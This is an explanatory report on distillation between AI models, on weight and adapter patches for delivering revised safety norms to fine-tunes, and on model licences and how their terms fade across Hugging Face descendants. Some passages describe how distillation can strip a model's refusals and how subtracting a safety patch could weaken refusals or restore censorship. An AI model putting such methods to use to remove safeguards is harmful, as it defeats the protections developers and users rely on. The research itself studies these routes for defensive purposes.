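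Students can also pick up habits from closed models. SWE-agent-LM-32B is a coding model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and trained on recorded runs of Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents by the order in which they read files, edit them and run tests. On a scale from 0 (identical habits) to 1 (nothing in common), this student and its teacher were 0.25 apart, about half the distance between other pairs. Both had a distinctive tendency to create a file and immediately run a test. These habits were visible in the recorded runs, so the student could learn them without any hidden signal. The two agents also worked inside the same supporting software, which may account for some of the similarity.

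Closed developers allege that rivals distill their models on a very large scale without permission. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

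Anthropic returned to the subject in September with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic now attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) puts the total for five campaigns at almost 200 million and reports that OpenAI has described similar activity and attributed it to DeepSeek.

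The accusations are contested. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026) that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded when their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, was published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, but objects to competitors using it to take abilities from its models. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as part of a long-running debate over where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

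US officials have also accused Moonshot of IP theft over its Kimi K3 model, but in July researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claims (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On September 8, the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how widespread distillation is in China's AI industry.

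If the allegations are true, how the data was collected would affect which of Claude's norms were passed on. According to Сизов, Anthropic says the campaigns targeted skills such as coding, data analysis, reasoning and tool use. Such data would contain few answers on contested questions, so Claude's norms on those questions would have to transfer through the indirect routes that worked unevenly in the laboratory.

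But WDEZ reports a different allegation, that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Customers ask about anything, including elections. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of ten million such conversations concerned a disputed election, the student's maker would have 1,000 examples of how Claude answers, many more than the 30 that were enough for Taiwan.

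Anthropic warned in February that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to retain Claude's safeguards. This must be true of the filters that run around Claude on Anthropic's servers, since they are not part of its answers. Whether refusals carry over depends on which answers the maker keeps in the training data. Someone collecting useful answers has good reason to discard refusals, and the models distilled from R1 show how completely a norm can disappear when the data leave it out. But a maker who kept even a few refusals on some subject might transfer them very effectively.

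A student model trained on exchanges from May to July 2026 could learn only the norms that Claude followed in those months. If Anthropic later revised those norms, a company that denied having used Claude's answers would have a reason not to announce that it was adopting the update, since the announcement could suggest that it had used them.

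## Experiments on delivering a revision to existing descendants

Software companies fix installed programs by publishing patches, small files that change only part of a program. Several research teams have tried something similar with language models. If this approach worked for norms, the maker of a fine-tune could adopt a revision without writing new training data or starting again from a newer model.

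### Adding the revision to a fine-tune

The simplest kind of patch comes from subtraction. Let W be the weights that the developer first released, W′ the same weights after further training on the revised norm, and F the hospital's fine-tune of W. The difference W′ − W is the change that the revision made. The hospital scales it by a number λ and adds it to its own model:

patched F = F + λ(W′ − W)

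Three invented weights are enough to show the calculation.

| Weight | W | W′ | W′ − W | F | Patched, λ = 1 | Patched, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Second | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.14 | +0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Only the hospital changed the first weight, and the patch doesn't change it. Only the developer changed the second, so a full-strength patch gives the hospital's model the developer's whole change to that weight. Both changed the third, in opposite directions, and the patch produces a value that neither of them trained. In a real model many weights will be like the third, so only testing can show whether the patched model has both the medical skill and the new norm.

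The method has four conditions. The two models need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. They also need a common ancestor, because otherwise corresponding weights serve different functions. *Enemray* (2026), which adapts language models to the Arabic dialect Hassaniya, states that such transfers assume this. The developer must publish the revised weights. Publishing only the difference would also reveal them, since anyone with W could add it to get W′. Finally, whoever maintains the fine-tune must be willing to apply the patch.

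OpenAI's hosted models don't meet these conditions for gpt-oss, so to patch gpt-oss fine-tunes this way, OpenAI would have to train gpt-oss itself on the current Model Spec and release the result.

### Moving updates between related models

An early version of this arithmetic gave the effects of chat training to models that lacked it. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the weights of the base version of Llama 2 from those of Meta's chat version, then added the difference to Llama 2 models that had trained further on Chinese text. One of these models, also fine-tuned to follow instructions, originally gave unsafe answers to 66% of prompts about insults and 37.5% of prompts about crime. Adding the difference cut these rates to 7.5% and 2.5%.

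Some models lost part of their ability to answer in Chinese. At full strength, a second model without instruction tuning answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese, and often replied in English. Adding the difference at half strength raised this to 99.9%, but unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. An instruction-tuned model from the same family still answered safely and in Chinese at half strength. A developer therefore could not recommend one value of λ for every descendant, even within a single family.

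Results still vary. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used the same method on two Qwen3 models trained on Cantonese. The smaller model scored 3.18% above the official chat model that supplied the difference, and the larger one scored 2.55% below.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, 2025) moved updates between the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. A late revision would need to move from a newer version to an older one, which they call backporting. They took the change that chat training had made to Llama 3.1's weights and added it to the base version of 3.0. The resulting model scored 44.7% on competition mathematics, compared with 28.8% for Meta's own chat version of 3.0. It matched Meta's version on following instructions but did worse on difficult science questions, scoring 25.9% against 31.5%.

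Another of their experiments is closer to the hospital's situation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.0 separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added each fine-tune's change to the chat version of 3.1. At λ = 1 this is the same as patching the fine-tune, because F + (W′ − W) = W′ + (F − W). On a test of general knowledge in each language, the Turkish score stayed at 43.2%, the Malagasy rose from 30.8% to 32.3%, and the Sinhala rose from 29.0% to 32.3%. The patched models therefore kept the skill the fine-tunes were made for, but they were not tested for whether they had also taken on the newer model's norms.

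An update can fail to transfer even between models with a common ancestor. Lin and colleagues also treated five snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, as if they were successive releases, and fine-tuned each on mathematics. Adding the fourth snapshot's fine-tuning update to the fifth snapshot raised its score on school mathematics from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the fifth directly. Adding the first snapshot's update instead lowered the score to 19.6%. They conclude that the two models must be close together for the transfer to work, meaning that mixtures of their weights also perform well. Further training brought the score up to 78.6%, but it required the training data that a patch is supposed to make unnecessary.

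### Small patches for safety

Those teams mostly patched models they had prepared themselves, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tried patches on models that other people had published. They wanted to make one patch from each model family's official chat model and use it on every other model in that family.

To make it, they ran harmful and harmless prompts through the chat model and recorded its internal signals at the end of each prompt. Subtracting the average signal for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, v. The patch then changes selected tables of weights in each layer:

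ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of a table's output that points along v, by 20% in the main version for small models. The patch is a small file that an operator can attach or remove.

Han and Takahashi compared it with two earlier methods, RESTA and SafetyLock, on eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (seven public fine-tunes and the base model). RESTA subtracts the weights of a deliberately unsafe version of the chat model from those of the normal one and adds half the difference to each fine-tune. SafetyLock adjusts a model's internal signals while the model runs. The table gives average scores out of 100, and higher is better.

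| Model | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Relatives, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With the new patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

All three methods made the models safer on average, but SafetyLock also made them refuse many more harmless requests. The new patch and RESTA had the same overall average, and RESTA reached it without extra refusals. None of the three methods restored the knowledge scores that the fine-tunes had lost. But three of the eight models scored lower overall with the new patch than without it. On four relatives of a much larger Qwen model, resistance to harmful requests rose by 5.6 points while acceptance of harmless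 ones fell by 7.6.

These figures are approximate because three AI judges labelled the answers by majority vote and agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of them. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the gains as a rough guide.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) patches a model without changing its weights. The patch is 50 artificial tokens placed before every prompt, with values learned in training rather than taken from real words. For Llama 2 7B, it adds 0.003% to the parameter count. The team trained the patch to make the old model imitate a safer one, first on the safer model's answers and then on pairs of answers in which the safer model's was marked as better. On one test, the patch reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA adapter about 200 times larger.

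This approach has fewer requirements because the safer model only has to supply text, so its weights can stay private and it can come from another family. It also worked in refusal tests on models compressed to four bits per weight. But Arif and colleagues trained each patch for the model that would use it, so a patch made for the original release might not suit the hospital's fine-tune. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) offers some encouragement, reporting that small add-ons trained on a base model still worked, without retraining, on a version that had since gone through extensive post-training. For people who publish LoRA adapters instead of whole models, *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a trained "translator" that corrects an adapter's weights for safety as it loads, without the adapter's training data.

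A developer that revises its norms every year would need several patches, which can interfere with one another. Arif and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on a set of very provocative prompts, all of which drew toxic output from the unpatched model. Their toxicity patch cut that share to 43%. Averaging it with a patch against gender bias put the share back at 100%, and training the bias patch on top of the toxicity patch gave 83%. The best compromise was to train a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, mixing in old examples. That nearly eliminated explicit gender bias, but the toxic share still rose from 43% to 58%.

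### Contested norms remain untested

Huang, Lin, Han, Arif and their colleagues measured skills, toxicity, gender bias and refusals. None of them tried to deliver a change in how a model treats a question that divides the public, such as a disputed election. Gender bias comes closest, but the goal was to remove a stereotype rather than choose between two defensible ways of answering.

Contested norms may be harder to move. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusted the internal signals of 14 models along a direction that contrasts care with respect for authority. If the direction captured a general outlook, the models' answers to a question about political ideology should have shifted too, but only four models' answers shifted as predicted. The paper suggests that a single question is a noisy measure and that chat training discourages models from stating political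 positions. The election revision also concerns what comes first in an answer on one subject, and there may be no single direction that controls this.

R1 and R1-1776, Perplexity's uncensored version, could be used for a direct test because their weights are public. A researcher with enough computing power could add the difference between their weights to someone else's fine-tune of R1. The researcher could then ask the fine-tune the questions that R1 had censored and check whether it still did its own job.

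### Retraining distilled students

The difference between a teacher's old and revised weights usually can't be applied to a distilled student. R1 is about 20 times the size of its student DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so a change to R1's weights doesn't correspond to any change in the student's. A difference between two versions of the Qwen model that the student started from might fit, but it would deliver Alibaba's revision instead of DeepSeek's. Changing what a student learned from its teacher requires further training.

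Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, developed a method for people who don't have the data used in the distillation. It needs pairs of good and bad answers, and some ordinary text to stand in for the missing data. From the pairs they calculate g, the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the student's preference for the good answers. From the ordinary text they estimate G, which records how strongly changes to the weights would alter the student's general output. The repair is one step from the old weights θ:

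new θ = θ − β(G + cI)⁻¹g

Here β sets the size of the step and c keeps the calculation stable. Dividing by G effectively shrinks the step wherever it would disturb the student's other behaviour.

The team repaired six student models with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Scores for truthfulness improved by 1.6% to 6.1% and scores for everyday morality by 5.3% to 8.6%, while the students' ability to predict text worsened by at most 1.6%. The percentages refer to a log-odds score, so they don't show how many answers changed. The students were also very small by current standards, and the norms were uncontroversial. One pair is used to teach that fortune cookies come from San Francisco and not China, and another that repaying a loan is better than keeping the money. The method could also use pairs about elections, but nobody knows how well it would work on them.

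Tang and Yen tried to remove the attitude to risk that their students had picked up from correct answers to science questions. They gave further training of one of three kinds to students of the original Qwen3 teacher and students of its harm-accepting version. The first two kinds were supervised training and preference training on a publicly available safety dataset. The third used preference pairs written to resemble the test. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each student avoided harm after this training.

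| Student | Teacher | No further training | Supervised | General preference | Targeted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

After supervised training on safety data, the students almost stopped avoiding harm, complied with at least 60% of the requests on a standard test of harmful prompts, and lost much of their accuracy on science questions. A well-meaning maintainer who chose this method would have made the model far worse.

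Both kinds of preference training helped, but neither removed the difference caused by the teacher. With general preference training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0, while the gap between the two Qwen students shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8. The harm-accepting teacher's Granite student, once retrained, avoided harm more often than the original teacher's untreated student, so it would pass a test that required only that level, even though a gap remained. The equivalent Qwen student would still fail. Granite also became more cautious when only property was at risk, choosing the practical option in 69% to 75% of those scenarios instead of 86% to 93%.

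Another option is to replace the old model and transfer its special skill to the new one. *Heirloom* (2026) does this for assistants personalised to a phone's owner. It transfers answers instead of weights, so the old and new models don't have to be related. The hospital could similarly have its old fine-tune write medical notes and train the developer's revised model on them. This is itself distillation, so it could also transfer some old norms, though probably not the election norm.

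### Who would apply a patch

Almost any maintainer has enough compute to do the arithmetic for a fine-tune of a closely related open model, but testing the result takes more work. The hospital would have to choose λ, check its medical notes again, and look for unexpected side effects, such as a Chinese chatbot switching to English. In return, it would get a better answer to a question about elections that its staff may never ask. Han and Takahashi point out that organisations often cannot repeat safety training on the fine-tunes they use, because of the cost, release deadlines or undisclosed training recipes. A ready-made patch would remove much of that work, but it would not give organisations a reason to update their models.

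The developer also has reasons not to supply patches. It would have to keep training and testing an old release when it would probably prefer people to move to the new one. If the fine-tune's maker has lost interest, someone else could publish a patched version, but users would still have to find it and switch to it. Licence terms that require updates, along with notices on model hubs, might add some pressure to update.

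More people might install the revision if it came with better skills. A maintainer who would ignore a patch about elections might install one that raised a mathematics score from 28.8% to 44.7%, and the new norm would come with it. The maintainer might not know about the norm, because nobody can identify one by reading a file of weight differences.

The same method can deliver a revision that the public would reject. Subtracting W′ − W instead of adding it pushes a model away from the revised norm. Someone could subtract Perplexity's change from an uncensored descendant of R1-1776 to try to bring the censorship back, or publish a patch that adds censorship and call it a safety update. Han and Takahashi warn that reversing their patch could weaken refusals, and they favour a staged release with checks for misuse over open publication. This would also keep the patch from many of the small developers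 who need it for their fine-tunes.

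## Licence texts, and audits of how far their terms travel

A patch reaches a fine-tune only if someone chooses to install it. A developer can try to make installation a duty by setting it as a condition in the licence for its weights. For a time, several well-known model licences included an instruction to keep up with new versions.

### A duty to use the latest version

In 2022 the BigScience research workshop released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, under one of the new Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). These licences forbid a list of harmful uses. One kind, OpenRAIL, otherwise lets people use, modify, sell and redistribute a model free of charge, as long as they pass on the use restrictions.

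Clause 7 of BigScience's licence gave the licensor the right to restrict use that broke the licence, to update the model electronically and to modify its output. It also required users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, repeats the clause word for word. Neither text explains how a licensor could update a file on someone else's computer.

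The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, explains that BigScience was thinking of critical failures that might cause unforeseen harm. Users would then have to make reasonable efforts to move to a version that fixed the problem. But the clause doesn't mention emergencies. Users objected that it could oblige them to pay for a switch every time a new version came out, even if the new version was worse.

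Google put a similar duty to update in its first terms for Gemma, its family of open models, in February 2024. Willison (2024) disliked it for another reason: running your own model protects carefully tested prompts from updates that would break them. The duty conflicts with what many people who hold copies want, which is a model that doesn't change.

The duty was also weaker for descendants than for copies. Under the Stable Diffusion licence, a fine-tuner has to bind its own users to the use restrictions, but these don't include the duty in clause 7 to make reasonable efforts to use the newest version. The fine-tuner must pass on a copy of the licence but may otherwise set different terms for its own model. Under this licence, the hospital in the earlier example would have had to make reasonable efforts to use the newest original, but a clinic that downloaded the hospital's fine-tune might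 have had no such duty. The licence also doesn't define how much effort is reasonable for a hospital that would have to repeat its training to update.

Later licences dropped the requirement to update. The *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, is a revised text dated November 24, 2022, three months after the Stable Diffusion licence, and the RAIL Initiative lists the removal of the update duty as its main change. BigCode, a project that builds models for programming, kept only the licensor's right to restrict use that breaks the licence, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) state that Google may update Gemma from time to time, but no longer require users to adopt the updates.

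Even the change in Gemma's terms did not reach every copy. The Decoder's *Google updates and expands its open source Gemma AI model family* reports that Gemma 1.1 came with more flexible terms of use. The software company Ollama distributes a compressed copy of the model, which its *gemma:7b* page describes as updated to version 1.1, but the page carries the licence from February 21, 2024, which contained the duty to update.

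### Licences that a developer can change after release

*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much stronger version of clause 7. Ordinary open-source licences grant permission permanently. Microsoft, for example, could not retract the licence for its WizardLM-2 model after deleting the file. Under a "modifiable" licence, a developer could require everyone to move to a newer version, add restrictions on use, or end permission altogether. The licence's name would include an "M", as in M-MIT or M-Apache 2.0, to warn users about these powers.

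The proposal limits the powers in four ways. The developer has to act in good faith, so it could not revoke a licence in order to start charging or to hurt a competitor. It has to treat all licensees alike. Anyone who has redistributed the model must pass the notice on to their own users. Everyone gets time to comply, and should get more when the change is harder to make.

Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a model that analyses how people move, published to help prevent workplace accidents. If the developer learned that others were using the model for mass surveillance, it could ban that use for everyone and give users 30 days to comply. If the model turned out to disadvantage women when identifying workers who needed a break, the developer could ban that use too and offer software to address the bias.

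A norm changed by public consultation would qualify under the draft licence only if the change served one of three purposes: correcting shortcomings such as bias or failed guardrails, protecting the developer from liability, or preventing harm to society. The developer must also act on "reasonably demonstrable assumptions".

In the election example, the participants wanted answers to start with the certified winner. Their vote is evidence of a preference, but the draft licence requires a shortcoming, a liability or a harm. The developer could argue that the old answers mislead voters by leaving out who won, or that giving both camps equal space is itself a bias. It would need evidence beyond the vote, such as a study in which people formed false beliefs after reading the old answers. A licensee could reply that the developer had chosen the old norm deliberately and defended it until the consultation.

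Among other revisions, OpenAI's principles for users under 18 would probably qualify because they are meant to prevent harm. So would the accessibility principle that Anthropic took from its consultation, because the company credits it with reducing stereotype bias. OpenAI's clarification on political content might not qualify, because it would be difficult to argue that a model harms society by being too reluctant to write a leaflet about a tax.

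A developer could avoid the problem by adding a fourth purpose before release, namely to adopt the published result of a public consultation. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that companies might include outsiders when deciding whether to use these powers. But anyone downloading the model would then be agreeing to norms not yet written.

That would add to an objection that Gagnon and colleagues accept: some people will avoid models under modifiable licences because they could lose access or have to remove a model from a finished product. Gagnon and colleagues reply that companies increasingly build products that can run on different language models, and can use existing tools to monitor licence changes. They add that developers might publish models they would otherwise keep private, since the commitment would no longer be permanent.

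The point about interchangeable models holds for a business that uses an unmodified copy and can switch by changing a few settings, but not for the hospital, whose model's medical training exists only as changes to one set of weights. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that replacing an AI model takes much more testing than replacing ordinary software.

They also have no reliable way to tell people about a change. The systems that most sites use to share code and models cannot push a new licence to someone who has already made a copy, and they have no "kill switch". A notice may have to pass through several fine-tuners, some of whom have abandoned their projects. The paper suggests making users sign up for announcements, but predicts that some will see this as gatekeeping. Without some such measure, the 30 days could pass before the clinic that uses the hospital's fine-tune hears of the change.

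The chip company NVIDIA already has a narrower version of this power. Its licence for open models allows it to change the terms to comply with legal and regulatory requirements (NVIDIA, 2024). Users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model and any models derived from it. A consultation creates no legal requirement, so NVIDIA could not use this clause to impose the result of one.

Another clause in NVIDIA's licence could protect old norms from revision. Users automatically lose their rights if they weaken a safety guardrail in the model without substituting a similar one. Some revisions call for fewer refusals, as in OpenAI's example of a paragraph criticising conversion therapy. If a trained refusal counts as a guardrail, a fine-tuner who removed it to follow such a revision might break the licence. NVIDIA has since published another agreement and intends people to use works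 under it "permissively" (NVIDIA, 2026).

Use restrictions can become outdated too. The 2022 Stable Diffusion licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and everyone who distributes a descendant must keep that restriction. According to the RAIL Initiative, a user who has fixed the problem behind a restriction must ask the licensor for a separate licence.

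### Apache, MIT, Llama and Gemma

Most models on Hugging Face that state a licence have a permissive one, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, the best-known examples, which allows almost any use as long as the user gives credit. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted the licences of 605,367 models and found that 63% were permissive. Another 19% were written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL and Meta's licence for Llama, and often restrict use.

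The table compares four sets of terms. The Llama column describes version 3.1, which is still popular. Its entry on distillation comes from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). The Gemma column covers the models before Gemma 4.

| | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma before version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must users update? | No | No | No | No, though the first terms asked for reasonable efforts |
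| Can the developer end permission? | Not at will; patent rights end if the user brings certain patent lawsuits | The text does not mention it | If the user breaks the terms | If the user breaks the terms, who must then delete every copy and descendant |
| Forbidden uses | None listed | None listed | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy | Those in Google's prohibited use policy |
| Distillation | No specific terms | No specific terms | Allowed, but the new model's name must start with "Llama" | The student counts as a derivative, so its maker must pass on the use restrictions |

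Under all four licences, people who follow the terms can keep an old version for as long as they like. Gemma's comes closest to giving the developer a way to act later, because in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) Google reserves the right to update the list of forbidden uses. Google could use this to forbid a new kind of misuse, but the policy restricts what people do with a model, not how the model responds. To apply the election norm, Google would have to turn it into a rule for users, perhaps by forbidding them to publish answers that leave out the certified winner, and the model would still produce such answers.

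Meta's naming rule may be more useful to a developer that wants to spread a revision, because it makes descendants easier to find. The Llama 2 licence banned using the model's output to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allows this if the new model has "Llama" in its name, so if the maker obeys the rule, the name identifies Llama as the teacher model. The base model tag often omits this information.

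Google has since given up most of its control. According to Willison (2026), Gemma 4 is under Apache 2.0, without the extra terms that came with earlier Gemma models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has the same licence. Willison also describes Ornith-1.0, a programming model that DeepReinforce built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and released under MIT. Neither Google nor Alibaba could use its licence to make DeepReinforce adopt the result of a consultation.

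### Whether anyone could enforce these terms

Henderson and Lemley doubt that US courts would enforce most of the conditions in model licences. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people may not need permission to copy them.

US copyright protects work by human authors. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the value of each weight. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it comes from code that a person wrote.

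A developer might claim that its weights contain a protected collection of training data, but AI companies gather most of that data from other people. The claim would also help writers and artists suing these companies, since they too argue that models contain copies of training material.

A developer could rely on contract law instead, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. If one person posts a model's answers online and another trains a student model on them, the second person hasn't agreed to the developer's terms. The Gemma terms define such a student model as a derivative, but that definition may not bind someone who never accepted the terms. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright does not protect.

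As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, although people were plainly breaking them. Licences for open image generators almost always forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent, but many people made such images anyway. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that produced such images, but no developer had sued.

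Henderson and Lemley partly welcome this, because they think companies should find it difficult to create legal duties simply by posting terms on a website. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. The same concern applies to a duty to update, which would let one company decide when thousands of others must change their models. A public consultation might make that decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't give the company a copyright it lacked.

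Each time a model is passed on, it also becomes less clear who could sue. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) gives a hypothetical case in which BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass people online. It is unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or only the company in the middle. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, was testing a similar question in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio, arguing that people who buy a product can enforce the open-source licence on the software inside. If courts accepted this argument for models, people who receive outdated answers might be able to enforce any duty to update in the licence.

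Distillation also raises the question of whether a licence applies at all. The lawyer Pamela Chestek raised this in 2025, when the Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as an open-source licence, was reviewing a set of licences for AI models. *Please review revised ModelGo licenses* (Duan, 2025) quotes and answers her objections. Chestek wrote that it might be "entirely unknowable" when such terms apply to a model trained on another model's output. A supporter had argued that this would matter little because licensors would sue only the worst commercial offenders. Chestek replied that conscientious people would then avoid the model while others ignored the rules. Clause 7 could likewise have deterred careful users without making careless ones update.

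RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* leaves enforcement to each licensor and describes the restrictions as a deterrent. It advises licensors to contact the offender first and treat court as the exception. This might work quite well for a revised norm, because a hospital might install a ready-made patch if it came with a polite message. But the developer could send the same message without a licence.

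### Duties that come from legislation

The EU AI Act does not generally require those who modify or deploy a model to adopt its developer's later changes. Gagnon and colleagues point out that open-source models have no blanket exemption from the Act. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's supply-chain duties as transparency and documentation. A company that modifies a general-purpose model heavily enough can become a provider and have to keep its own documentation. A company that deploys a high-risk system has to follow the provider's instructions for use, which could include installing an update. But these duties exist to meet the Act's own requirements, which do not include following a developer's preferred way of answering election questions.

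California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to act against people who modify their models, but only to protect one mandatory feature, which puts hidden marks in AI-generated content. The developers' licences must require licensees to keep this feature. A developer that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A legislature could protect a norm in the same way, but legislators would then choose the norm.

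General negligence law may create some pressure to update. Gagnon and colleagues argue that a company could be at fault if it knows of a security flaw in software it redistributes and ignores the available fix. They consider flaws in AI models just as serious. A court might similarly find fault with the operator of a school chatbot who had ignored published protections for teenagers, but it would be much less likely to do so over the order of sentences in an answer about an election.

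### How far licence terms stay visible

Xu and colleagues observe that laws such as the EU AI Act assume that a model's restrictions remain visible as others build on it. To test this, they collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags and descriptions to identify 1,033,781 direct links between a parent model and its descendant. They found 1,916 models that had no recorded parent and whose licences restricted harmful uses. These models had 133,812 descendants within ten links.

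A program classified the licences by looking for prohibitions near words for harms such as surveillance or malware. The researchers tested it on 200 licences that a person and a language model had classified. Of the licences the program flagged, 96% contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of all the licences in the test that contained them.

The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 hops. As a formula, after *h* hops it is roughly:

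visible share = 0.5^(h/1.31)

This gives 59% after one hop, 35% after two and 20% after three. If the original release in the hospital example had come with use restrictions, a model like the compressed merge, three hops away, would have about a one in five chance of still showing them.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many models are auditable, meaning that the public record is good enough to determine which restrictions apply to them. A model is not auditable if its own licence or an ancestor's is missing or unclear, or if it merges parents with conflicting licences and there is too little information to settle the conflict. After one hop, 38% of descendants were auditable. The share was above half at some points between two and four hops, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. The share can rise from one hop to the next because each hop contains different models.

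The researchers define the "governance horizon" as the first hop at which no more than 20% of descendants are auditable, which is the seventh. They call the result robust because the horizon stays at the seventh hop with a 10% threshold and moves only to the sixth with a 30% threshold. But a 40% threshold moves it to the first hop, because only 38% of direct descendants are auditable. The record is therefore inadequate, even for direct descendants, for a developer that needs to know the terms of most of its model's descendants.

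An auditable model may still have the wrong licence. If a descendant of an OpenRAIL model declares a permissive licence, Xu and colleagues call it inconsistent but count it as auditable, because anyone can see the contradiction. Missing licences were the main reason models were not auditable. Merges with both restricted and unrestricted parents were slightly more likely to declare a permissive licence (6.6%) than merges whose parents were all restricted (4.5%).

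For comparison, the researchers looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to keep them open, and scored the licence of each dependent package from 0 for permissive to 1 for the strictest. The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The first step weakened the terms about as much as on Hugging Face, but the decline did not continue towards zero.

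Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the way people reuse software. A Python package includes a machine-readable list of the other packages it needs, so anyone can follow the chain. A fine-tune contains its parent's altered weights and needs no working link to the parent. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the two groups also differ in the licences tracked. The GPL sets conditions on sharing, while the licences on the hub restrict harmful uses, and people may be more willing to drop one kind of term than the other.

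### Simulated remedies

The team then simulated two rules the hub could use to fill in missing licences. Under inheritance, a model without a licence takes the strictest licence among its ancestors. Mandatory declaration works the same way, except that the hub assigns a restrictive licence if no ancestor has a licence. The table shows the average governance horizon, in hops, when the hub applies each rule to a given share of the models with missing licences.

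| Share of missing licences covered | Inheritance | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Licence inheritance has almost no effect until the hub applies it nearly everywhere. Many models have no ancestor with a usable licence to inherit, and one gap makes the status of the models below it uncertain. A third rule, under which a model inherits only if its ancestors agree, did about as well as ordinary inheritance.

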